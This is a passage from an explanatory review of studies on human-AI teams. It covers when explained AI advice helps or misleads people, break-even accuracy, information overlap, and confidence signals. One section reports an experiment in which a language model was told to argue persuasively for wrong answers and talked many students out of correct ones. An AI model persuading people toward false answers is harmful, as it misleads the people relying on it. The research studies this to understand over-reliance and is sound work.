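The last two columns are the agreement rate and the recovery rate. Low and middle performers adopted right answers equally often, but low performers corrected far fewer wrong ones. Much of that difference existed before the AI gave any advice, because low performers were already worse at the task. If each group's unaided accuracy was the same on the videos the AI judged correctly as on those it misjudged, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 15 points for low performers and about 8 for each of the other groups. Under the same assumption,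 right advice raised accuracy by about 26 points for low performers, 9 for middle performers and 3 for high performers.

In this experiment, the low performers' greater room for improvement mattered much more than their being worse at noticing errors. The AI was also right three times as often as it was wrong, which increased the gains. For the high performers, the small gain when the AI was right and the loss when it was wrong cancelled out.

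Sorting people by a test score and then measuring their improvement from that same score can exaggerate the lowest group's gains, because some of them had a bad run. The exaggeration seems small here, since the low performers scored 53 percent in an earlier round of 20 videos without AI, close to their later 51 percent. The high performers scored 83 percent in that earlier round, so luck may have raised their later score of 88 percent and hidden a small benefit from the AI.

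No group showed complementarity on average. Low performers remained well below the AI, middle performers about matched it, and high performers matched their unaided score. The middle group varied most: 20 people improved and 11 got worse. Six middle performers said they had ignored the AI, and four of them scored lower in the final stage. Ignoring advice can't by itself make anyone less accurate, so those four drops were probably due to chance or fatigue, and some of the other seven drops may have been too.

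To catch an AI's errors, a person also needs to be competent on the particular cases it gets wrong, which their overall accuracy doesn't show. Participants working alone recognised 75 percent of flowing vessels but only 57 percent of stalled ones. Inkpen and colleagues built three versions of the AI, all 75 percent accurate. One made most of its mistakes by calling flowing vessels stalled, and people corrected 68 percent of its errors. Another mostly missed stalled vessels, and people corrected only 48 percent of its errors. Middle performers who used the first of these versions went from 70 to 80 percent accuracy, above the AI's 75, although there were only eight of them.

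### Lay people judging moles

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) added explanations in their study, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. They are a different team from the Xu and colleagues who compared people with GPT-5-mini. Nature Medicine published the study in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI.

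In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether photographs showed melanoma or an ordinary mole. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the AI was right on ten of them. Everyone saw the AI's answer and its confidence. One group saw nothing else, while the other groups also saw a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that can analyse images. The table shows how many points people's accuracy changed with each kind of help.

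| Help | All images | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| The same, plus a heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| The same, plus similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| The same, plus a written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Kinds of help that improved accuracy more when the AI was right also reduced it more when the AI was wrong, as one would expect if explanations mainly made people follow the AI more. Written explanations had the largest effect in both directions. Compared with showing only the AI's answer and confidence, they raised accuracy by about 5 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 6 when it was wrong. They still improved overall accuracy because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong.

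The four kinds of help did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. There is stronger, though not overwhelming, evidence that written explanations did more harm than the plain answer when the AI was wrong (p = 0.035). Across all four groups, accuracy rose from 69.7 to 75.8 percent, which is augmentation, but it stayed below the AI's 83.3 percent, so there was no complementarity.

Most of the gain came from recognising ordinary moles, where accuracy rose by about 11 points. Half the photographs showed melanomas, so an overall rise of 6 points means accuracy on melanomas rose by only about one point. Someone using such a tool to decide whether to see a doctor would care most about accuracy on melanomas.

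The written explanations misled people by presenting ambiguous features as clear signs, although they seldom described features that weren't in the photograph. In one case, the AI labeled an irregular but benign mole a melanoma, with the explanation that its two halves did not match. A lay reader can see the asymmetry in the photograph but may not know that benign moles can be asymmetric.

Lay participants were also poor judges of explanation quality, which three dermatologists rated for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, people given written explanations were still 9 to 12 points more accurate than those shown similar images or heat maps. They benefited from following the AI, largely regardless of the quality of the text. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may have made the texts sound confident, so more tentative explanations might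 have misled people less.

### Physicians on a harder task

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians with an average of six years' experience looked at photographs of skin diseases and typed as many as three possible diagnoses, without a list to choose from. The AI was right about 79 percent of the time.

| Physicians' accuracy | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis right | 11.5% | about 33% |
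| Right diagnosis among the three | 16.1% | about 60% |

When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed, whatever kind of explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resisted the AI's errors. The lead author's interpretation, quoted by MIT, is that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against her training, while a lay person may use the same text to form an opinion.

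The accuracy figures do little to support that interpretation, though it is plausible. The physicians' first diagnoses were right only 11.5 percent of the time, so even if wrong advice had persuaded every one of them, their accuracy could have dropped by only about 12 points. This assumes that they were as accurate on the images with wrong advice as on the rest. The lay participants started at about 70 percent, so their accuracy could have dropped much more.

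The physicians were also reluctant to accept good advice. The diagnosis they listed first was right in about 33 percent of cases, while the AI was right in about 79 percent. So when the AI was right, they listed its diagnosis first at most about two times in five. Many evidently listed it second or third. People who often reject advice will seem good at resisting bad advice, even if they can't tell it from good advice.

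Written explanations gave physicians the smallest improvement in first diagnoses, 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 for the answer and confidence alone. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.27), so it doesn't show that explanations made physicians less accurate. The explanations did make physicians' confidence a better guide to their accuracy, raising the correlation between the two from 0.08 without AI to 0.49 (p = 0.018). Among lay people, the same kind of explanation made confidence a worse guide to accuracy when the AI was wrong.

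The two experiments can't isolate the effect of expertise, because the physicians had a different and much harder task. Xu and colleagues therefore gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. This comparison is more informative, although students and physicians differ in more than their knowledge of skin disease.

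### Low accuracy and deference

Xu and colleagues also asked who was most likely to defer to the AI. They called participants deferential if they never gave a right final answer when the AI was wrong. By this definition, deference was about 7 percentage points more common among medical students than among physicians (p = 0.037). Before seeing the AI's advice, deferential lay people had been right 65.8 percent of the time, compared with 72.5 percent for other lay people. Among physicians, the gap was about 19 points. The researchers conclude that the people who most need help are also the easiest to mislead.

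Some of the link between low starting competence and deference follows from how deference is defined. A person who ignores the AI but doesn't know the answers also misses the images used to measure deference, and so counts as deferential. A physician who was right on 11.5 percent of such images and never looked at the AI's advice would miss both images in a pair 78 percent of the time.

The definition affects the lay result too. A lay participant avoided the label only by being right on at least one of the two images the AI misjudged, and many who did so were presumably right on that image from the start. One more right answer out of 12 adds 8.3 points, which is more than the 6.7-point gap between the groups. The comparison by Inkpen and colleagues is better evidence because we can use it to estimate how many of each group's errors would have happened without the AI. It also suggests that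 low performers were easier to mislead, but by less than the raw rates imply.

The order of the advice affected deference to the AI more than accuracy. Some participants gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, while others saw the AI's advice first, decided, and then reconsidered with the advice hidden. Final accuracy was about the same in both orders for lay people (p = 0.65) and physicians (p = 0.57).

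Seeing the AI's advice first raised the share of lay people who deferred to the AI by an average of 8.4 percentage points, though the increase was not significant for any kind of explanation. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, with written explanations. Columbia DBMI presents this as a weakness in clinicians' resistance to bad advice. The finding supports asking doctors for a diagnosis first if the aim is to preserve their independent judgement, but nothing in the experiment suggests that doing so makes more of their final diagnoses correct.

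### Other ways of measuring competence

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) compared radiologists with doctors from internal and emergency medicine on the same X-rays. Both groups received advice with or without marks on the image showing what it referred to. The non-radiologists benefited considerably from the explained advice. But all the advice was correct, so the study shows only that less competent people have more to gain, not whether the marks would have helped either group reject wrong advice.

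A right answer can also come with a wrong explanation. Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues say in *Imperfections of XAI* that earlier research neglected this problem. *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) tested wrong explanations on 136 people identifying birds, and found that both the explanations and people's expertise affected how much they relied on the AI and how well the human-AI team performed. Expertise could be a disadvantage here, because an expert who spots a false reason may reject the right answer that came with it, while a beginner may accept both.

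Familiarity also changes how people perceive explanations. In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) showed 96 people examples that explained how an AI had classified handwritten digits. The digits were either familiar or from Kannada, an Indian script the participants didn't know. Response times and judgements of the AI's correctness and helpfulness differed sharply between the two sets of digits. These are mostly measures of perception, which the earlier melanoma studies showed can differ widely from accuracy.

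Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, tested the kind of reading patients do when they open their own medical records. In 2019, they asked 4,302 online workers whether a sentence from a radiology report described something normal or abnormal. Some saw an AI's answer, and some also saw the words it associated with that answer, such as "normal" and "clear". The researchers took the majority answer of three readers for each sentence, which was right more often when readers saw the words as well as the AI's answer.

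Explanations helped mainly on sentences that readers without AI had gotten wrong. On those sentences, explanations raised accuracy from 76.4 to 88.9 percent when the AI was right and from 25 to 50 percent when it was wrong. The second result contrasts with the dermatology experiment, where explanations for wrong answers reduced accuracy. Genc and colleagues suggest that some explanations revealed the mistake by linking an abnormal finding to irrelevant words such as "left" or "canal". Readers could see without medical training that "left" is a poor reason to call something abnormal.

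The study doesn't show that less competent people benefit more. It measured starting competence by how a separate group had answered each sentence, so a wrong answer indicates a hard sentence more than a weak reader. The measure of readers' self-confidence also came from that group. Explanations had a significant benefit on sentences where confidence was low and no significant benefit where it was high, but the two estimates are too imprecise to establish that they differ. The paper is also inconsistent about the AI's confidence, since its text states that explanations helped more when the AI was confident, while its regression table shows the benefit when the AI was not.

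Several studies have looked at personality instead of skill. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 people decide on loan applications with different explanations. People who enjoy demanding thought, which is a different trait from skill at judging loans, were no more accurate than others, even though this trait had mattered on the harder half of the meal task by Buçinca and colleagues.

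Farmer and Ho (2025), in *Examining Interactions Between User Characteristics and Explanation Modalities on Inducing Complementarity*, found that the best form of explanation in a geography-guessing task depended on people's experience and on openness, a personality trait. They suggest tailoring explanations to the user. That would be worth trying, but the results on personality conflict, so measured skill at the task is a safer basis for tailoring for now.

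### Whether explanations raise competence

The person's competence may also change as she uses the AI. Over months, she could get better at the task itself or learn when the AI tends to be right. Either would improve her decisions with the AI, but only getting better at the task would help her without it.

Experiments have also given people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether participants were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback, and these supplied 98 of the 370 effect sizes. The table compares teams with the better of the person or the AI alone, so a positive g means complementarity.

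| Conditions | Effect sizes | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, no feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All, feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations, feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

When the AI gave explanations, feedback was associated with an improvement of 0.60 (interval 0 to 0.94). The Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit a model in which feedback matters than one in which it doesn't, was 21 with explanations, which is fairly strong evidence that feedback matters. Without explanations it was 0.59, which slightly favours no effect.

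Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations produce complementarity only when feedback lets people learn how reliable the AI is. That is plausible, but the data can't establish it because no study in the collection varied feedback experimentally. The comparison is between experiments that also had different tasks and participants. The researchers found the same pattern after adding the meta-analysis's other moderators to their model, but this only accounts for characteristics that someone recorded. The estimate for explanations with feedback also comes from just 24 effect sizes, and its interval includes a small loss.

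In two experiments described earlier, the review tasks by Bansal and colleagues and the prediction tasks by Marusich and colleagues, explanations did not significantly improve accuracy even though every participant received feedback after each case. Feedback may be necessary for explanations to help, but it is evidently not enough, at least within a single session.

The re-analysis also can't show whether people became more competent, because every team score comes from decisions made with the AI present. In three studies with results for each case, people learned over time to side with a better-performing AI when they had useful information. They were learning about the AI, and someone who has learned to follow an accurate AI on difficult cases may be no better at judging those cases alone.

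To find out whether the benefit lasts, researchers would have to test people alone, let them work with an AI that either gives explanations or doesn't, and then test them alone again on new cases. They would also need a group that practises without AI, because practice alone can improve performance. The dermatology experiment hid the AI from some participants in its second round, but they were reconsidering the same images, so they could repeat the AI's answers from memory.

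There is some evidence that people can learn about a task from AI explanations. Cau and Spano describe a nutrition experiment by Gajos and Mamykina in which people read an explanation without a recommendation and then made their own decision. People who enjoy demanding thought learned more about the task than others did. Leaving out the recommendation may matter because people then have to work out an answer instead of copying one.

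Incorrect AI explanations damaged people's own knowledge of how to do the task in a study by Spitzer, Holstein and Morrison (2025), according to a summary from Prolific, a company that recruits research participants. If that result holds up, a wrong explanation could make people less accurate on later cases, even when they decide without the AI.

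## How the model's reliability changes the result

A more accurate AI gives a person more right answers to adopt, so her score with its help usually rises, but the AI's own score also becomes harder to beat.

### The break-even condition

Joint accuracy is p × agreement rate + (1 − p) × recovery rate, where p is the AI's accuracy. The team beats the AI when this sum is greater than p, which happens when:

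(1 − p) × recovery rate > p × (1 − agreement rate)

The left side is the share of all cases in which the person corrects the AI. The right side is the share in which she loses a right answer by not adopting it. Rearranging gives the break-even condition:

recovery rate ÷ (1 − agreement rate) > p ÷ (1 − p)

The right side is now the odds that the AI is correct, which are 4 to 1 for an AI that is 80 percent accurate. To beat that AI, the person has to be more than four times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to reject a right one.

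In the LSAT experiment by Cohen and colleagues, students who saw the AI's reasons had an agreement rate of 89.2 percent and a recovery rate of 47.5 percent, which gives a ratio of 47.5 ÷ (100 − 89.2), or 4.4. The AI was right on 60 percent of the questions, so its odds of being right were 1.5. Because this is well below 4.4, the students were more accurate than the AI. With the same two rates, they would be less accurate than an AI that was right more than about 81 percent of the time.

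| AI alone | Students with the same two rates | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72.5% | +12.5 |
| 80% | 80.9% | +0.9 |
| 90% | 85.0% | −5.0 |
| 95% | 87.1% | −7.9 |

On 1,000 questions, an AI that is 95 percent accurate makes 50 mistakes. The students would correct about 24 of them and change about 103 right answers to wrong ones. To beat this AI with the same recovery rate, they would need to agree with more than 97.5 percent of its right answers.

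People's scores still rise down the table as the AI gets more accurate. A hospital that has to keep a doctor in charge would therefore gain from buying the better AI, even though the doctor's final decisions would be less accurate than the AI's alone.

These calculations assume the two rates stay fixed, but experience with a better AI may change both. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier experiments in which participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person. In one, participants relied more on the more accurate of two AIs, although nobody had told them how accurate it was. In the other, participants first saw only correct answers from the AI and received feedback on their own performance. They then relied on the AI more and made more errors when it was wrong.

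So the agreement rate may rise while the recovery rate falls. If the students' rates moved to 97 and 20 percent, the ratio would be 6.7 and the break-even point would rise to about 87 percent. A larger fall in the recovery rate would lower the break-even point instead. A better AI's remaining mistakes may also be harder to spot.

### Information overlap and double-counting

To use an AI's answer well, a person has to know how much new information it gives her. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70 percent of the people who have it and 1 percent of those who don't. Based on one flag alone, a patient's chance of having the disease is 6.5 percent. If both flag the patient using separate evidence, the chance is 83.1 percent.

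Suppose both flags come from the same blood test. The second flag adds no information, so the chance is still 6.5 percent. A doctor who doesn't realise this will count the test twice and believe the patient almost certainly has the disease. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

In Amin and colleagues' model, a person has to estimate a quantity. She and the AI each have some cues from a pool, such as symptoms and test results. Information overlap, written λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. If the AI has ten cues and she has six of them, λ is 0.6. She knows how reliable she and the AI each are, but she treats their evidence as independent.

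The table shows who makes the smallest errors, assuming the person's evidence is as informative as what everyone knew beforehand. The AI's information is shown relative to hers, so 1 means the AI alone does as well as she does alone.

| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | Never | AI's information below 1.55 | Above 1.55 |
| 0.67 | Below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | Above 1.10 |
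| 0.85 | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

When less than half of the AI's evidence is familiar, even a weak AI helps. Above one half, a weak AI does harm because the damage from double-counting outweighs the little it adds. Above a second threshold, 0.75 here, the team is never the best choice.

An ideal decision-maker would account for the overlap and never do worse with the AI than without it. But a person who keeps ignoring the overlap will do worse than the AI alone once the AI is accurate enough.

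Making the AI more capable doesn't necessarily reduce the overlap. Suppose the AI can draw on 100 cues and a doctor knows 40 of them. An AI that picks up 20 at random will share about 8 with her, and one that picks up 60 at random will share about 24. In both cases, she already knows about 40 percent of the AI's cues. The overlap changes if the AI gains a new kind of evidence, such as a sensor, or if its developers train it to predict what people miss, as Amin and colleagues recommend. Their paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show how often real overlap is high enough to do harm.

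### How a more capable AI can lower accuracy

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same six researchers, applies the model to choices between two answers. It also adds trust, written β, which is the weight the person gives the AI's evidence divided by the weight she should give it. At β = 1 she gives it the weight she should, and at β = 0.5 she gives it half that.

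If she ignores the overlap completely, her accuracy with the AI is Φ(r), where Φ is the standard bell-curve function that turns r into a probability, and:

r = (τH + βτA) ÷ √(2(τH + β²τA + 2βλτA))

Here τH and τA measure how informative her evidence and the AI's are. The top of the fraction is the strength of the combined evidence, and the bottom is its noise. The last term, 2βλτA, is extra noise from the overlap in their evidence, because an error in a shared cue pushes her judgement and the AI's in the same direction and does not average out.

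Take a person who is 76 percent accurate alone, gives the AI full weight, and already has 90 percent of its evidence. The formula gives:

| AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|
| 58.8% | 75.4% |
| 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 73.7% | 76.0% |
| 76.8% | 76.8% |

The human is slightly less accurate with the better AI in the second row than with the AI in the first. She is more accurate with the AI than alone only when the AI is more than 73.7 percent accurate, and above 76.8 percent the AI alone is more accurate than the two together.

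Double-counting lowers accuracy only slightly in the model. For someone who gives the AI full weight, the largest possible loss is about 1.4 points, regardless of her own accuracy or the amount of overlap. She can lose more only if she also overtrusts the AI. Double-counting alone therefore can't explain the big drops in accuracy that some experiments found when the AI was wrong.

When a person gives the AI less weight than it deserves, a weak AI that repeats what she knows does less harm, but a strong AI needs less accuracy to outperform the team on its own. With an overlap of one half, the AI alone outperforms the team once its accuracy reaches about 80 percent if she gives it half weight, or about 82 percent if she gives it full weight. Kong and colleagues conclude that full trust isn't always the right target for someone who ignores overlap.

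### The same questions with two models

Kong and colleagues tested the model on data from ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The experiment randomly assigned each worker one of two language models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Workers gave an answer and their confidence in it, saw the AI's response, and then gave a final answer. The analysis covers 2,199 pairs of initial and final answers from 315 workers.

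Accuracy rose from 61.2 percent to 82.4 percent. The human-AI team was also more accurate than the AI alone, but only with some of the AIs.

| AI | AI alone | Worker with AI | Estimated overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 85.1% | 0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 78.7% | 79.5% | 0.13 |

Workers did significantly worse than GPT-4o alone (p = 0.002) and about as well as Llama alone (p = 0.55). The two models' accuracies fall on either side of the 81 percent break-even point calculated from the LSAT rates, though that point may differ for these workers, who had their own rates. A newer model would probably be more accurate than GPT-4o on these questions, and so even harder to improve on.

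Workers in this experiment gained 8.1 points more from GPT-4o than from Llama. Kong and colleagues attribute about 93 percent of that difference to GPT-4o's greater accuracy, and a test showed no sign that workers treated the two models differently.

The data provide little evidence about the model's most surprising prediction. The larger of the two overlaps, in mathematics, was only about 0.2, but with the trust that Kong and colleagues estimated, a weak AI would do harm only at overlaps above about 0.86. The data also rule out that workers ignored overlap completely, though they don't show how much of it workers noticed.

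Kong and colleagues estimate that workers gave the AI's information about a quarter of the ideal weight (β = 0.285). The estimate is low partly because of how the researchers measured that information. They ran each AI up to 50 times on a question and used the share of right answers as the strength of its evidence, but workers saw only one response and didn't know that share. Workers followed GPT-4o in about 70 percent of the cases where it disagreed with them, which suggests caution more than severe distrust.

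Trust calibration means matching how much people rely on the AI to how likely it is to be right. To see how much it could help, the researchers simulated settling each disagreement with whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the AI's record on that question. With GPT-4o, this meant using the AI's answer in about 92 percent of disagreements, and it raised accuracy by 2.6 points, to 87.7 percent. That is still slightly below GPT-4o's accuracy alone, so better-calibrated trust would not have produced complementarity.

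With Llama, the rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers. The rule used only two numbers, while workers could read the response and judge its reasoning. Kong and colleagues think this advantage mattered more with the weaker AI. That is encouraging for explanations, but every worker saw a full response, so the experiment can't show how they would have done with the answer alone.

### Confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones

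A less accurate AI can lead to higher joint accuracy if its confidence shows when it is wrong. Suppose a person and an AI are each right 55 percent of the time, and the AI is confident exactly when it is right. She can follow it when it is confident and use her own answer otherwise. If she is also right on 55 percent of the questions it gets wrong, their joint accuracy is 55 + 0.45 × 55, or about 80 percent. Another AI is right 66 percent of the time but equally confident about every answer. Its confidence doesn't help her identify its mistakes, so if she relies on that alone, she can do no better than follow it every time and score 66 percent.

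The second AI could still be perfectly calibrated. If it reports 66 percent confidence in every answer and is right 66 percent of the time, its confidence is accurate on average but useless for choosing which answers to reject. AUC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation.

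Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested this with 110 people, each assigned to one of five AIs. Participants watched 100 three-second animations of coloured dots and judged which of four colours was most common in each. After answering, they saw their AI's answer and confidence and could change their minds. They then learned the right answer.

| AI's accuracy | AUC | People before advice | People after advice |
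|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

People reached 78 percent accuracy with the least accurate AI, 11 points more than with an AI that was right more often but whose confidence did not indicate when it was right. The least accurate AI's advantage over each of the three AIs with lower AUCs was statistically significant. It also produced the clearest complementarity, because people using it scored 21 points higher than either they or the AI did alone.

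This works only if the person can do better than guessing when the AI is unsure. Li and Steyvers show that someone who is guessing should always follow the AI, so the more accurate AI is always better for that person. Feedback after every trial may also have helped participants learn what the confidence figures meant.

In practice, an organisation may rarely have to choose between an accurate model and one with good separation. Li and Steyvers compared 102 versions of older open language models, including Llama 2 and Falcon, on a reading-comprehension test. The more accurate versions usually had higher AUCs (a correlation of 0.84), though some had low accuracy and a high AUC. An organisation choosing between models would therefore need to measure both on its own cases.

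### Explanations from accurate and inaccurate models

Few experiments vary both the AI's accuracy and its explanations. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) did so with the card game blackjack in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. An AI looked at images of the cards and recommended a move, such as taking another card. Its concept explanation listed what it had detected, such as the total of the player's hand and the dealer's first card. Players could compare this list with the cards in front of them.

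One version of the AI was 98.9 percent accurate in tests. The researchers trained another on cards with differently designed aces and sevens, so it misread ordinary ones and was 81.3 percent accurate. They counted a move as right if it matched a standard strategy guide.

| AI | Recommendation only | With concept explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 84.6% | 91.0% |
| Inaccurate | 78.1% | 81.4% |

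Players scored 74.4 percent in a first game without AI. Across both versions of the AI, explanations significantly improved accuracy, though only on a one-tailed test (p = 0.042). The gain was larger with the accurate AI, but each group had about 13 people, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

With explanations, players who had the inaccurate AI did about as well as that AI did in tests. Those who had the accurate one remained about 8 points below it, as the break-even condition would lead one to expect. (Some may have had good reasons to play differently from the guide.)

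In other groups, players could correct the listed features and see whether the recommendation changed. With the inaccurate AI and no heat maps, players who made corrections scored 84.3 percent, compared with 75.7 percent for those who didn't. Players chose whether to make corrections, so those who did may have been more attentive or skilled. Across the whole experiment, making corrections did not significantly improve accuracy.

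Furby and colleagues also asked 12 doctors with dermatology experience to diagnose ten images each, with an AI that was right on 70 percent of them. When doctors corrected the listed features, they agreed with the AI's original diagnosis 65.6 percent of the time, compared with 81.8 percent when they made no corrections. The researchers see the lower figure as better-calibrated trust because it is close to the AI's accuracy. But doctors could agree with the AI 70 percent of the time and still agree with it in the wrong cases. The AIs in both studies were image networks with older designs, not language models.

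### Telling people how accurate the AI is

Stating the AI's accuracy would be the simplest way to calibrate trust. Kokje and colleagues asked 94people to judge 192 pairs of faces, some without AI and some with predictions from an AI. All the predictions came from Facenet, a 2015 face-recognition model that was about 93 percent accurate, but participants believed they were using different AIs. They read that one was 95 percent accurate and another 70 percent, and they saw no figure for a third.

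When people were told that the AI was 95 percent accurate, or were given no figure, they did significantly better with it than without it. When they were told it was 70 percent accurate, the improvement narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056). Results did not differ significantly among the three conditions, whether the AI was right or wrong. The stated accuracy evidently did little to change which predictions people accepted. That isn't surprising, because an overall figure doesn't show which predictions are wrong.

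Participants as a group never beat the AI. When an AI is 93 percent accurate, a person who corrects half of its mistakes must reject fewer than 4 percent of its right answers to beat it. When the AI's accuracy was not stated, 40 of the 94 participants scored higher than the AI, but 30 did so with no AI at all. Each score came from only 48 pairs, so luck would put some people above the AI.

In another experiment, 75 people saw the AI's prediction either alone or with its similarity score for the two faces. A score near the AI's cut-off marks a borderline case, so people could have used it as a measure of confidence. Showing the score raised accuracy by about 1 point overall. The improvement came entirely from cases where the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, people did slightly worse with the score, though that difference could be due to chance.

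Kokje and colleagues calculate that even an AI with a 2 percent error rate would misidentify about 4,700 passengers a day at Heathrow Airport. A border officer who corrected 47.5 percent of those errors would have to accept more than 99 percent of the AI's right answers to be more accurate than the AI alone.

### Advisers who are always right or always wrong

People can also learn how reliable an AI is by using it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave students tricky two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability. Students answered alone and then discussed five of the questions with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never.

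In the largest experiment, with 420 students, the fifth question was the one each student had already answered correctly with the most confidence. The AI always argued for the wrong answer to that question. Some students had seen the right answer after each earlier question, and others had not. Some had no conversation with the AI and saw only a message stating its answer. The table shows how many students gave up their right answer.

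| What students saw | After four right answers from the AI | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Answer only, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Answer only, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, students learned to resist the unreliable AI. Without it, they followed an AI that had been wrong every time about as readily as one that had been right every time. (The difference between 38 and 48 percent could be chance.)

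These results also suggest that the recovery rate falls as people see the AI be right. After conversations with feedback, students kept their right answer 79 percent of the time if the AI had always been wrong, but only 33 percent of the time if it had always been right. Deferring to an adviser with a perfect record is sensible and usually raises accuracy, but it also makes people more likely to miss the rare mistakes of a reliable AI when their job is to catch them.

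Jones and colleagues found that students relied heavily on the AI from the start, and did so less only after feedback showed that it had been wrong. Students without feedback rated the always-wrong AI as incorrect more often than the always-right one, but they followed both equally often on the last question.

Students' prior knowledge gave them some protection against the AI's wrong arguments. In the first conversation of the two earlier experiments, students felt very sure of their answers and the AI had no track record yet. Among students who disagreed with it, the AI persuaded 84 percent when it argued for the right answer and 57 percent when it argued for the wrong one. On the last question, where students had felt least sure, it was as persuasive when it was wrong as when it was right. Both experiments used GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn.

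In the largest experiment, 42 percent of students gave up a right answer after a conversation with the language model, compared with 17 percent when they saw only the answer. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers described the bare answer as a hint from an "experimental" AI, which may have made students more wary. They also told the language model to be as persuasive as possible, so an ordinary assistant explaining a wrong answer might persuade fewer people.

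## Explanations compared with independent judgements and automatic routing

Many students in those experiments had the right answer but abandoned it after reading the AI's argument for a wrong one. An organisation can prevent this by recording each person's answer before they see the AI's, then combining the two with a fixed rule. It can also let the AI decide some cases alone and save people's time for the rest. Neither method requires anyone to judge the AI's reasons. Comparing these methods with explained advice shows whether using people's effort differently would make decisions more accurate, and how much control people would give up.

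### Separate judgements with a tie-breaker

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, also without AI advice, and that person's answer is final.

Suppose people are right on 70 percent of yes/no cases, the AI is right on 80 percent, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 100 cases, the first person and the AI are both right on 56 and both wrong on 6. They disagree on the other 38, and the second person is right on 70 percent of those, or about 27. The tree therefore gets about 83 right, more than a person or the AI alone, and uses 1.38 human judgements per case. In practice, the same cases are often hard for both people and AIs, so the gain is smaller.

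Berger and colleagues simulated the tree on ten existing datasets, which contain more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. They worked out what the tree would have decided for every pair of people who had judged a case without AI, then compared the tree's accuracy with that of people who had received the AI's advice. Several of the datasets come from experiments described earlier, including the 2024 melanoma study and the review tasks by Bansal and colleagues.

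| Task | Tree's lead over AI advice, in points | 95% interval | People per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 6.7 | 3.0 to 10.3 | 1.49 |
| Predicting rearrest | 5.8 | 4.6 to 7.1 | 1.38 |
| Skin lesions, biopsy or not | 4.7 | −3.3 to 12.1 | 1.35 |
| Deepfake videos | 4.6 | 1.1 to 7.8 | 1.42 |
| Melanoma or mole | 3.3 | 1.0 to 5.7 | 1.33 |
| True or false headlines | 3.0 | −4.2 to 9.9 | 1.48 |
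| Colonoscopy, experts | 2.2 | 0.9 to 3.5 | 1.20 |
| Book reviews | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 | 1.22 |
| Colonoscopy, non-experts | 1.1 | −0.1 to 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Beer reviews | 0.3 | −1.7 to 2.3 | 1.30 |

The tree did better than advice on all ten tasks, by 4.45 points when Berger and colleagues pooled them, though four of the intervals include zero. But it also used 20 to 49 percent more human judgements, so the comparison is not at equal effort. A fairer test, which Berger and colleagues did not run, would give the advised group the same extra staff, for example by calling in a second person whenever the first rejects the AI's answer.

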